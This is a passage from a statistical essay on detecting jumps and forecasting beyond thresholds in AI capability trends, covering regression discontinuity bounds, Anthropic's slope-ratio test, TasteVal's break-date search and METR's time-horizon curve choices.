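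The analyst can also leave out the models nearest the line, which are the most likely to be on the wrong side of it by mistake or to have been deliberately kept below it. With a compute error of 0.3 decades, leaving out everything within 0.1 decades of the line removes only about 36% of the misplaced models. Removing 95% would require leaving out half a decade on each side, which is the whole window. The narrower exclusion is still worth trying as a check on bunching, although it would discard six of the 14 models just above 10^25. Leaving out one model at a time discards less data and shows whether a single system is producing the result.

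Adjusting for release date adds only one parameter. With so few models, it may be better not to fit it, but to use Ho and colleagues' estimate of a yearly gain of 0.3 units and repeat the analysis with 0.1 and 0.5. However, their estimate assumes that capability rises linearly with log compute, so using it biases the analysis towards finding no jump.

Adjusting for the developer is much harder. Those 14 models come from 11 developers, and a developer with models on only one side of the threshold can't help us estimate the jump. Meta trained models on both sides with similar methods, but Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B are 0.8 decades apart in compute. At 0.39 units per decade, we would expect a gap of about 0.3 units between them even without a jump.

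Even with accurate compute figures, the test could detect only a very large jump. Suppose there were 14 usable models on each side of 10^25 FLOP and their scores scattered by 0.2 capability units around the trend. With a bandwidth of half a decade, the estimated jump would have a standard error of about 0.15. To have an 80% chance of being statistically significant, a real jump would need to be about 0.42 units, which is more than a tenfold increase in compute normally adds.

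Finally, the analyst should report the estimate over a range of bandwidths, but the pattern can be hard to interpret. Random error in the compute data blurs a jump into a smooth S-shaped curve, so the estimate of the blurred 8-point jump grows as the window widens, just as the false jump on the smooth logistic curve did in the previous section. To distinguish a blurred jump from a gradual rise, the analyst would need to know how large the compute errors are, and for most models near these thresholds only the developers know that.

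## From a jump at the threshold to a forecast beyond it

Suppose an analyst has accurate compute figures and finds a convincing jump at 10^25 FLOP. The local line above the threshold has a height $\hat\alpha_+$ at the threshold and a slope $\hat\beta_+$, so it is tempting to forecast the score $d$ decades further on as $\hat\alpha_+ + \hat\beta_+ d$. But a window that suits the jump is usually too narrow to measure the slope. If $n$ models lie evenly across a window of width $h$ above the threshold, and each score has noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of the forecast is about

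$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(4 - \frac{12d}{h} + \frac{12d^2}{h^2}\right).$$

With 14 models in half a decade of compute and 3 points of noise, the standard error is 1.6 points at the threshold but 9.8 points two decades above it. A window twice as wide, with twice as many models, lowers these errors to 1.1 and 3.0 points. The narrow window also leaves out the largest models, which are most like the ones the analyst wants to forecast.

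### Three futures after a 5-point jump

Even a perfect measurement of the jump leaves the later scores open. In an invented example, scores on an index with no ceiling rise by 10 points per decade and reach 50 at 10^25 FLOP, where they jump to 55. The table shows three ways the curve could continue, with the old line for comparison:

| Future | Slope just above the threshold | Score at 10^25.5 | Score at 10^26 | Score at 10^27 |
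|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gain persists | 10 | 60 | 65 | 75 |
| The gain fades over one decade | 5 | 57.5 | 60 | 70 |
| The slope also rises | 15 | 62.5 | 70 | 85 |
| Old line, no jump | 10 | 55 | 60 | 70 |

The gain might fade if it came from one developer's methods and other developers built most of the larger models, which followed the old line. In that case, the jump would not help predict scores at 10^26 FLOP and above. If the slope rises as well as the level, adding 5 points to the old line will give a forecast that is 10 points too low at 10^27 FLOP.

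The slope just above the threshold differs between the three futures, but an estimate from the 14 models in the half-decade window would have a standard error of 5.6 points per decade, which is larger than the difference in slope between neighbouring futures.

The larger the new models are, the fewer it would take to settle the question. At 10^26 FLOP, neighbouring futures are 5 points apart, and the average of three models has a standard error of 1.7 points. At 10^25.5 FLOP, the futures are only 2.5 points apart, so the same certainty would take 12 models. The new models should come from several developers, because three from one company might only show that the company is still ahead.

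They should also be about the same age as the models near the threshold. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that a year of better methods improves models as much as about 0.8 orders of magnitude more compute, or 8 points on this scale. A model released a year later could therefore score 68 at 10^26 FLOP even if the gain had faded completely.

### A limit on how far the curve can bend

A forecaster who can't tell which future will happen can still limit the possibilities by assuming that the slope changes gradually. Let the curve have height $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$ at the starting point, and let $M$ again be the limit on the size of its second derivative. At distance $t$ the slope can then differ from $\beta$ by at most $Mt$. Adding up those differences from 0 to $d$ gives

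$$\big|m(c+d) - (\alpha + \beta d)\big| \le \frac{M d^2}{2},$$

where $m(c+d)$ is the true average score $d$ decades above the threshold $c$. With $M$ at 10 points per decade squared, the true score lies within 5 points of the straight-line continuation at one decade and within 20 points at two. For a curve that starts at 55 with a slope of 10, the range is 60 to 70 at 10^26 FLOP and 55 to 95 at 10^27.

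Okamoto and Ozaki (2024), in *Bounds on Extrapolated Treatment Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, apply this limit to a different unknown, the outcome that people above a cutoff would have had without the treatment. They combine it with monotonicity, the assumption that the average outcome never falls as the running variable rises. Smoothness tends to narrow the range most near the cutoff, while monotonicity is more useful farther from it.

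The two assumptions together can also narrow the range more than either does alone. In the example, each alone allows a score as low as 55 at 10^27 FLOP. But with $M$ at 10, the slope takes at least a decade of compute to drop from 10 to zero, and by then the score has risen to at least 60. If the score can't fall afterwards, the range at 10^27 is 60 to 95.

These ranges assume the analyst knows the starting height and slope exactly. If both are instead estimated by fitting a line to the 14 models in the half-decade window, a 95% interval that allows for noise and curvature extends about 10 points either side of the forecast at one decade of compute beyond the threshold, and about 31 points at two decades.

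The limit also rules out any new jump or kink. The fading gain in the table violates it for every value of $M$, because its slope changes abruptly from 5 to 10 at 10^26 FLOP.

### Where a value of M could come from

*Inference in Regression Discontinuity Designs with a Discrete Running Variable* (2016) gives a way to picture $M$. Over a stretch of length $L$, the curve can differ by at most $ML^2/8$ from a straight line joining its two ends. With $M$ at 10, the maximum difference is 1.25 points over one decade and 5 points over two.

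A forecaster can check a value of $M$ against past data. Suppose a straight line between the average scores at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP gives 30 at 10^23, but models at 10^23 average 38. The curve is 8 points above the line at the middle of a two-decade interval, so $M$ must be at least 16, ignoring noise. Past data can show that a value of $M$ is too small, but not that it is large enough.

*Bias-Aware Inference in Fuzzy Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2019) suggests plotting some of the most sharply bending curves that a given $M$ allows. The analyst starts with a small $M$ and raises it until the curves look implausibly erratic. The plots make the choice of $M$ easier to discuss, although two people may still disagree about what is implausible.

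Armstrong and Kolesár's rule of thumb is to fit a fourth-degree polynomial to all the data on each side of the threshold and take its largest second derivative. They prefer this to estimating the curvature near the threshold, which is harder than estimating the curve's height there. *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?* (2021) compares their rule with an alternative that fits a quadratic and doubles its second derivative.

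With few models, the choice of rule can decide the result. For the ten invented models used earlier to test polynomials, the fourth-degree rule gives an $M$ of about 383, which allows an error of 192 points at one decade, too large to be useful. The quadratic rule gives an $M$ of about 14, which allows an error of 7 points. The fourth-degree value is so large because the quartic treats all the noise as curvature.

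The quadratic rule is the more sensible of the two here, but it assumes the curve will bend no more sharply than it has so far. Caballero and colleagues' experiments with sharp breaks show how that assumption can fail.

### Why more flexible polynomials don't help

An analyst might prefer to estimate the curvature and let a polynomial continue it. With five equally spaced models and independent noise, as on each side of the earlier ten-model example, the variance of a forecast is the noise variance multiplied by these figures:

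| Degree of polynomial | One step past the last model | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 86 |
| 3 | 24.2 | 192 | 2,743 |
| 4 | 251 | 4,451 | about 160,000 |

Suppose five models are spaced half an order of magnitude apart in training compute, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point. Four steps past the last model, at 100 times its compute, the standard error of the forecast is 1.9 points for a linear fit, 9.3 for a quadratic, 52 for a cubic and 400 for a quartic.

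The error grows so fast because the highest power dominates a polynomial far from the data. An error in the coefficient on $d^K$ changes the forecast by that error times $d^K$, so the variance grows in proportion to $d^{2K}$. Far enough out, doubling the distance multiplies the variance by about 4 for a straight line and 256 for a quartic.

Angrist and Rokkanen (2015) ran into this problem with real data in *Wanna Get Away?*, which studies how Boston's selective public schools affect pupils well above or below the admission cutoff. At 15 percentile ranks above the cutoff for Boston Latin School, the estimated effect on mathematics scores changed sign when they replaced a quadratic with a cubic. Even 5 ranks from the cutoff, the cubic estimates were too noisy to use.

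### Methods for moving away from a threshold

Econometricians have developed several other ways to estimate an effect away from the threshold. They already know, for example, how pupils well above an admission cutoff did at the selective school, so they need to infer only how those pupils would have done elsewhere. Forecasting the score of the first model at 10^27 FLOP is harder in this respect, because there are no observations at that level of compute.

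**The derivative of the effect.** Dong and Lewbel (2015), in *Identifying the Effect of Changing the Policy Threshold in Regression Discontinuity Models*, start from the two slopes that a local linear fit already provides. If both curves are smooth, the slope above the threshold minus the slope below it is the rate at which the effect changes there. A simple extrapolation is

$$\tau(c+d) \approx \tau(c) + d\,(\beta_+ - \beta_-),$$

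where $\tau(c)$ is the jump at the threshold and $\beta_+$ and $\beta_-$ are the two slopes. In their main application, a Massachusetts scholarship based on test scores, the derivative was negative and strongly significant. The scholarship's effect on students' choice of a public college was therefore smaller for those with higher scores.

The derivative is 0 if the 5-point gain persists, −5 if it fades and +5 if the slope rises. The formula correctly predicts the gain over the old line at one decade in all three cases. At two decades it predicts a loss of 5 points for the fading gain, although the curve has settled on the old line. With 14 models on each side in half-decade windows, the derivative has a standard error of 7.9 points per decade, so the analyst could not tell the three cases apart.

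*Joint Inference for the Regression Discontinuity Effect and Its External Validity* (Okamoto, 2025) shows how to report the uncertainty in the jump and the derivative together. If the effect changes linearly near the threshold, the method also gives a confidence band for the effect at nearby points. A reader who accepts that assumption only over a shorter range can use just that part of the band. Okamoto searched 70 regression discontinuity studies published in leading economics journals from 2020 to 2024 and found none that reported the derivative.

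We need a further assumption to use the derivative to predict what happens if officials move the threshold. Dong and Lewbel call it local policy invariance, meaning that a small move does not itself change how the effect varies with the running variable. This is doubtful for a legal compute threshold, because if the European Commission raised its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, developers that had kept their models just below it might train larger ones.

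In Boston, Angrist and Rokkanen looked for other variables that explain the link between the running variable (admission rank) and later test scores. They assumed that, among pupils with the same earlier scores and demographic characteristics, rank doesn't help predict how well a pupil would do at either kind of school. This let them compare similar pupils with and without an offer, even far from the cutoff.

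Part of this assumption is testable. On each side of the cutoff, rank should no longer predict later scores once the analyst has adjusted for the other variables. This was largely true of pupils who applied for ninth grade, for whom the estimated effects well away from the cutoff differed little from those at the cutoff.

The assumption is much less plausible for training compute. A pupil's admission rank mostly reflects ability that other tests also measure, whereas more training helps produce a model's ability. Adjusting for the developer and release date would not remove that link. Adjusting for the model's loss might remove much of it, but loss is a result of training, and nobody knows its value for a model that doesn't exist yet.

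*Extrapolation in Regression Discontinuity Design Using Comonotonicity* (2025) also uses an additional covariate, but it assumes that if one group would do better on average than another with the treatment, it would also do better without it. This assumption is easier to believe for AI models, since more compute usually helps on both sides of a threshold. However, the method matches cases away from the threshold to cases on it, so it still needs observations at the level of compute in question.

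*Extrapolating Treatment Effects in Multi-Cutoff Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Cattaneo, Keele and colleagues, 2018) uses groups that face different cutoffs. Its example is a Colombian student loan programme that ranks applicants from 1 (best) to 1,000 on a national exam. One group qualified at rank 850 or better, and another only at 571 or better, so at rank 650 only the first group could get loans.

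At that rank, 75.6% of the first group and 70.6% of the second entered higher education. But at rank 850, the estimated rates without loans were 52.5% and 66.7%, a gap of 14.2 percentage points. Cattaneo and colleagues assumed that the gap without loans would have been the same at rank 650. After adjusting for it, they estimated that eligibility raised enrolment by 19.1 points (95% interval 8.0 to 33.6).

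This approach assumes that the two groups' curves would be parallel without the loans. At ranks worse than 850, where neither group qualified, the curves did not differ significantly in shape. That supports the assumption but cannot prove it for ranks between the cutoffs.

Okamoto and Ozaki think the assumption may be too strong and replace it with bounds. They assume that, without loans, enrolment would never fall as exam rank improves, and the first group would never enrol at a higher rate than the second. Under these assumptions, the first group's enrolment rate at rank 650 without loans would have been between 52.5% and 70.6%, so the effect is between 5.0 and 23.1 percentage points, before accounting for sampling error.

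Parallel curves are the most plausible of these assumptions for compute. Ho and colleagues' equation implies them, because it gives model families different starting levels but the same gain per tenfold increase in compute. If one family jumped at 10^24 FLOP and another at 10^25, we could use the second to estimate how the first would have scored between those levels without its jump. But the second family jumps too at 10^25, so this comparison cannot forecast scores above both thresholds.

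The European and American legal thresholds do not provide such a comparison either. A developer that sells in both places comes under both laws as its models grow, so the thresholds do not separate developers into two groups. *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs* treats cumulative cutoffs of this kind separately from cutoffs that apply to different groups.

Of these approaches, only the limit on curvature applies beyond the largest model. The forecaster has to assume that it holds there and choose $M$.

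### A procedure for jumps and forecasts

The analyst should therefore estimate the jump and make the forecast separately, using different data for each:

1. Choose the metric, the threshold, the rule for including models and the forecast distance before looking at the scores.
2. Test for a jump with local straight lines over several bandwidths. Report the change in slope as well as the jump, with an interval for each that allows for curvature.
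3. Fit several global curves to models across the whole range of compute, such as a straight line, a power law with a floor, a sigmoid and a broken power law. Leave out high-order polynomials. If the local test leaves a jump possible, fit each curve with and without one.
4. Refit each curve without the largest models and measure its errors on them. The gap between the remaining models and those left out should be about as large as the forecast distance.
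5. Weight the forecasts by their accuracy in that test, and report the weighted average together with every individual forecast.

One simple rule makes each weight proportional to 1 divided by the mean squared error. Suppose four curves give the forecasts for 10^26 FLOP from the earlier two-model example, and have these invented errors on larger models left out of the fit:

| Curve | Typical error on larger models (points) | Weight | Forecast at 10^26 FLOP |
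|---|---|---|---|
| Power law in the error rate | 4 | 14% | 36.8% |
| Straight line | 3 | 25% | 40.0% |
| Logistic | 2 | 55% | 55.9% |
| Exponential | 6 | 6% | 80.0% |

The weighted average is 50.8%. Equal weights would give 53.2%, so the weighting matters much less than the spread from 36.8% to 80.0%. If only three or four large models are available for the test, the estimated errors will be unreliable, so the analyst should also report the equally weighted average.

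The spread is not a confidence interval, because all four curves are smooth and could all miss the same break, and because it leaves out the scatter of individual models around a curve. For an index without a ceiling, the analyst can add the range $\pm Md^2/2$ around the straight-line forecast for several values of $M$, such as 5, 10 and 20. If that range is much wider than the spread, the curves probably agree only because they are similarly smooth.

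The forecast should also state a release date and what would count against it. In the example with the 5-point jump, if three models of similar age from different developers averaged about 60 at 10^26 FLOP, that would be good evidence that the gain had faded. The forecaster should then remove the jump from later forecasts, even if the original estimate at 10^25 was correct.

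## Breaks in published AI capability trends

Most published trends in AI capability plot scores against release date, not training compute, so a bend in such a trend is not direct evidence about any compute threshold. Training compute, training methods and inference compute all change over time, and any of them could make scores rise faster. For example, a model trained with far more compute than earlier models can score well above the trend over time and still be on the trend against compute.

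Analysts who look for breaks by date still have to choose a curve, a range of data and a date for the break, and these choices change the published results a good deal. They also usually try to find the date in the same data they use to test it, because nobody knows beforehand when progress will speed up. The 10^25 FLOP threshold doesn't have this problem, because lawmakers fixed it in advance.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

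Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company released to a small group of partners in April, includes a test of whether Anthropic's models are improving faster than before. Anthropic recalculated the ECI with a large set of mostly internal benchmarks to produce the Anthropic ECI (AECI). Few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ECI.

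For each of its models, Anthropic took the highest AECI across thinking and effort settings, then kept only the models that beat all its earlier ones. It fitted a two-piece line to these scores over time, with one slope before a breakpoint and another after it. The slope ratio is the late slope divided by the early one, so a ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it. Anthropic repeated the fit with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

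*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the card, gives the slopes behind the two ends of that range, in AECI points per year:

| Breakpoint | Early slope | Late slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The early slope hardly changes, but the late slope more than doubles because Mythos Preview is the only model after the second breakpoint and its score alone sets the slope. Mythos Preview came out 61 days after Opus 4.6, so a 1-point error in its score changes the late slope by 6 points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score a month later, the late slope would have been about 45 points a year and the ratio 2.9.

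An error of a point or more is quite possible. Few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, and Anthropic describes its error bars as quite large. Anthropic was most uncertain about which benchmarks to include. It removed families of benchmarks and groups of models in turn and found the ratio relatively stable. It also refitted the index at each earlier release date to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. This check resembles a test at placebo thresholds, but the card gives no figures for it.

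### A jump that looks like an acceleration

If the two lines in a piecewise linear fit must meet at the breakpoint, the fit can only represent a one-off jump in scores as a steeper slope. Anthropic does not say whether it required its two lines to meet. Either way, there was only one model after the breakpoint, so no fit could distinguish a jump from a change in slope.

In an invented example, a developer releases a model every three months and its scores rise by 15 points a year. One model then gains an extra 6 points. Later models keep the 6 points but improve at the old rate, so the true slope never changes. If the early line stays fixed and the bend is at the last model before the jump, the fitted late slope is:

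| Models after the breakpoint | Late slope (points per year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 29 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 23 | 1.5 |
| 8 | 19 | 1.3 |

Two years after the jump, the fit still overestimates the rate of progress by about 30%. If the first model after the breakpoint had come out after two months instead of three, the first ratio would have been 3.4.

The two explanations lead to very different forecasts. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates Mythos Preview's score from the chart at about 161. A year later, a model on a line with the old slope would score about 177, and one on a line with the steepest late slope would score about 228. The analysis also calculates that if a lasting acceleration made time horizons double every month instead of every three months, by the end of 2026 models would complete tasks that take a person more than five working years. Its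 author thinks this is unlikely and expects Mythos Preview to turn out to be an outlier.

The next model's result supports that view. Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's system card, says Opus 4.7 fell almost exactly on the old line. Anthropic put it about 1.0 point above the trend for models up to Opus 4.6, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview.

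Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and Anthropic fits only models that set a new record. Under this rule, one unusually good model can keep the ratio too high for some time, because the fit excludes later models until one of them beats its score. With Anthropic's figures for the two models, a line that starts on the old trend at Opus 4.6 would be about 3.6 times as steep as that trend if fitted to Mythos Preview alone, but about 2.3 times as steep if fitted to both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7.

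*Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size, and a rough calculation shows that this is plausible. The old trend rose 13.6 points a year on the figures used for Opus 4.7, so 5.8 points is about five months of progress. To gain five months, a model would need about four times the compute the trend predicts, by Ho and colleagues' estimates of the gains from compute and from better methods. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Mythos Preview used that much. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that the informal guess of 10^27 FLOP would be roughly on trend for the industry, though it could still be above trend for Anthropic.

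### Whether AI caused the bend

Anthropic ran the test because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI systems that speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. A slope ratio near 2 or above could indicate such a speedup. Anthropic accepts that its trend bent upwards but gives four reasons to think AI did not double the pace of progress.

Anthropic staff traced the gains they could identify to human research. The people involved told them in interviews that the models available at the time had not helped much. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic keeps the details secret, although it gave external reviewers more information.

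The slope up to Mythos Preview's release also cannot reflect that model's own effect on research, because any AI help in building it came from earlier models. Its effect would appear only in later models.

Anthropic also surveyed technical staff about how much Mythos Preview increased their productivity, and the geometric mean was about fourfold. But research also needs compute to test ideas at scale, and the company estimates that a fourfold gain in productivity less than doubles the rate of progress. It thinks doubling the rate would take a productivity gain about ten times larger. This is the weakest of the four arguments. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times, which is close to doubling. The survey was an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses, so the fourfold figure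 used in both calculations is uncertain.

Staff made several early claims that Mythos Preview had produced a major research result on its own. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real, but smaller or of a different kind than it had first seemed.

None of this explains the bend or implies that it will last. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, adds a little evidence. It used 11 evaluations instead of the previous 25. On this smaller set, Opus 4.7 scored 154.1, Opus 4.8 scored 155.5 and Mythos Preview scored 158.3, nearly 3 points below the value read off the original chart. Opus 4.8 did not set a record, so the slope ratios stayed the same.

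Mythos 5 advanced the frontier in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes its AI research capabilities as on the expected trendline of improvement. At the steepest late slope, the AECI would have risen by nearly 12 points in the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, compared with less than 3 at the old rate. The card's description is evidence against another surprise of that size, but weaker evidence against a lasting acceleration, because an expected trend that already included Mythos Preview would be steeper than the old one. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described it as no more capable overall than Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5.

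### A bend that lasted

Epoch AI found an earlier bend in the public ECI, in April 2024. In data up to December 2025, the best score rose by about 15 points a year after the bend, about 90% faster than before it. This implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

The faster rate has since held for new models. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year. At the rate from before April 2024, Astra would have scored about 159. A one-off jump in early 2024 would not explain the faster rise two years later, so the evidence for a change of slope is much stronger here than for Mythos Preview.

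These later scores do not show that the change happened in April 2024 in particular, because a two-piece line would also bend somewhere in the middle if the rate had risen gradually over 2024. They also do not show the cause, because more compute, better methods or more reasoning at the time of use could produce the same bend.

### Searching for the best date

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reports a much sharper acceleration. It measures how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. The model under test decides what to try, and a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Each attempt has 40 hours of computing time on one Nvidia H100 chip. Human experts attempted the same eight tasks under the same limits, and their best attempt at each task became the expert baseline.

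Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{compute the expert needs to reach a given score}}{\text{compute the model needs to reach the same score}}.$$

If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so the researchers compare them at the weaker one's final score. They then take a geometric mean over repeated attempts and over tasks. They compare models far from the expert's level with GPT-4 or Claude Opus 5.0 instead, and convert the result. This measure counts the chip time spent on experiments, not the compute used to train the model.

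The multiplier rose from 0.03 for GPT-4 to 2.30 for Claude Opus 5.5, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37 for the latter. A single exponential trend through the 17 frontier models fitted poorly, with an R² of 0.82. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore tried a break at each model's release date, provided that at least three models remained on each side, and fitted a separate line to the logarithm of the multiplier before and after it. They chose the date with the largest Chow statistic,

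$$F = \frac{(R_1 - R_2)/2}{R_2/(n-4)},$$

where $R_1$ is the sum of squared errors around the single line, $R_2$ is the sum around the two separate lines and $n$ is the number of models. The best date was 11 December 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The multiplier had doubled every 14.0 months before that date and doubled every 3.0 months after it. With two lines, R² rose to 0.96.

Choosing the date in this way makes the usual significance test too lenient, because chance makes some dates look better than others even when there is no break. With 17 models and a date fixed in advance, $F$ must exceed about 3.8 to be significant at the 5% level. The search takes the largest of about a dozen values of $F$. If there were no break and these values were independent, at least one would exceed 3.8 about 46% of the time. They are strongly correlated, so the actual rate is lower, but still well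 above 5%.

Jaffe and Sherburn did allow for this. They generated 3,000 artificial series with no break by resampling the errors around the single line, then repeated the whole search on each. Fewer than 0.1% of these series produced an $F$ as large as the 26.5 in the real data. The correction changed the result for their second measure, the performance multiplier, which compares the final scores of the model and the expert, however much compute each used. Its largest $F$ was 7.2, also in December 2025. The p-value would have been below 1% if the date had been fixed in advance, but it was 12% after allowing for the search, so they kept a single trend.

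The search therefore does not explain the break in the compute multiplier. But the test only rejects a single straight line on a logarithmic scale. A trend that steepened gradually would also fail the test, and two straight lines would still approximate the curve. Across resamples of the tasks and attempts, the best-fitting break date was 11 December 2025 in only 48% of cases and the release date of GPT-5.4 in another 20%. The 95% interval for the doubling time after the break is 1.7 to 5.0 months when the break date can vary and 2.3 to 4.8 months when it is fixed.

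The slope is less sensitive to other choices. In the same resampling exercise, a continuous line with a kink gave a median doubling time of 2.5 months, and separate lines gave 2.7 months. These estimates would probably differ more if a jump had caused most of the apparent acceleration. Leaving out the two newest models raised the median to 3.0 months, and a significant break then appeared in 82% of the resampled datasets.

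The choice of measure has a much larger effect. The performance multiplier doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant acceleration, although it came from the same attempts at the same tasks. Opus 5.5's final scores were only 14% better than the expert's on this measure, yet it matched the expert's scores with less than half the compute. When scores improve slowly with extra hours, a small lead in score saves many hours. An analyst measuring the quality of the final result would therefore report steady progress, while one measuring the compute needed to reach a given result would report a sharp acceleration.

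Jaffe and Sherburn also plotted the compute multiplier against the public ECI and found a break at the same model. The multiplier doubled with every 15.7 points of ECI before the break and every 4.6 points after it. Combined with the doubling times, these figures imply that the ECI rose by about 13 points a year before the break and 18 after it, or 1.4 times as fast. The rest of the multiplier's acceleration, a factor of about 3.4, comes from it growing more with each point of ECI. Research ability of this kind could therefore speed up sharply while a general index rises only slightly faster.

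A doubling time of 14.0 months means a 1.8-fold gain over one year, and one of 3.0 months means a 16-fold gain. The interval of 1.7 to 5.0 months corresponds to gains of about 130-fold to 5-fold. When the researchers put their faster estimate into an existing forecasting model, the median date for artificial superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, though they call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast.

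### Where a time-horizon trend starts

The best-known trend in AI capability comes from METR, a research organisation that measures models' time horizons. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it estimated how quickly the 50% time horizon doubles, using models released from three different starting years. The table applies each doubling time to the 320 minutes that METR then gave for Claude Opus 4.5:

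| Data from | Doubling time (days) | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 | 93 hours | 1,611 hours |

All three rows assume exponential growth, so the differences come only from the starting year, which works much like a bandwidth. The forecasts differ by a factor of nearly 5 after one year and 23 after two.

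Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes, the three trends predict 6.9, 7.9 and 9.4 hours for Opus 4.6. METR's estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes, above all three, but it depends heavily on how METR analysed the results, so it is limited evidence for choosing between the trends.

### Which curve to fit to each model

METR doesn't observe a time horizon directly. It gives each model about 230 tasks and fits a curve to its success rate. In the standard method, the chance of success is

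$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big),$$

where $t$ is the time that a skilled person needs for the task, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets the steepness. The 80% horizon is $h(1/4)^{1/\beta}$, so a shallow curve puts it far below the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6 it was only about a tenth as long.

In March 2026, METR published a test of how much the assumed curve matters. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the 50% horizon. METR demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered model was strictly better than the real one, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours. As with a global polynomial, distant data affect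 the estimate, so failures on tasks of a few minutes change a horizon of 12 hours.

The alternatives that METR tried fall into a few groups:

- **Other logistic fits.** One gave every model the same slope. Another capped the chance of success at 99.5%, to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks.
- **Other S-shaped or falling curves.** A Cauchy curve approaches 100% much more slowly than a logistic. A Weibull curve comes from survival analysis and treats failure at a task as a death.
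- **Flexible fits.** LOESS used the nearest half of the data at each point. The spline and the isotonic fit could take almost any shape so long as success never rose with task length. A rolling average used tasks within a factor of two in length.

For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for most models varied less because those models were further from the limit of the task set, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

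To compare the curves, METR left out one family of related tasks at a time and predicted each model's success on it. The logistic with a shared slope did best, another case where a less flexible curve predicted better. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently added more noise than information. LOESS, the Weibull curve and most of the other logistic fits did about equally well, so the test gives little reason to choose one over another. The predictions were also mostly within the range of task lengths, so the test is not strong evidence about which curve is right near the longest tasks.

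The choice of tasks mattered even more. Excluding the public tasks, which make up roughly 15% of the total, reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model had done unusually well on a few public AI research tasks. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR considers the high scores legitimate.

The table shows the effect on the most recent part of the trend. It keeps Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, although its horizon would also change somewhat under each method, and ignores a correction in March that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%:

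| Method for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doubling time since Opus 4.5 (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | 63 |
| Logistic with shared slope, all tasks | about 8 h 20 min | 113 |
| Standard logistic, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 170 |

Two neighbouring models are too few to estimate a trend, but when the newest model is near the limit of what the tests can measure, it has a large influence on any fit with a late start date. The first row would suggest that progress was speeding up beyond the fastest of METR's three trends. The last row would put the rate of progress between the trend from 2019 and the trend from 2023.

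Errors in estimated task length cause a further bias. METR found that about 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of 3 of its best estimate of a task's true length. Tasks recorded as very long are therefore more likely to be overestimates, which makes the strongest models look better than they are. METR added artificial errors to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes with the standard logistic and 7 hours 51 minutes with a shared slope, so the two curves almost agreed. METR warns against relying on these figures because the method extrapolates beyond the data.

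On some of the artificial datasets in the same exercise, the LOESS curve never fell below 50% success, so there was no 50% horizon to report. A local fit can find the 50% crossing only if the tests include enough tasks that the model usually fails.

All the reasonable alternatives stayed within METR's published intervals, which often extend by a factor of 2 in either direction. METR considers task selection the main source of that uncertainty.

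### An exponential or a sigmoid

All three of METR's trends assume that horizons keep doubling. They could also level off, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026). The paper, dated February, fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025:

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 d + \delta_2).$$

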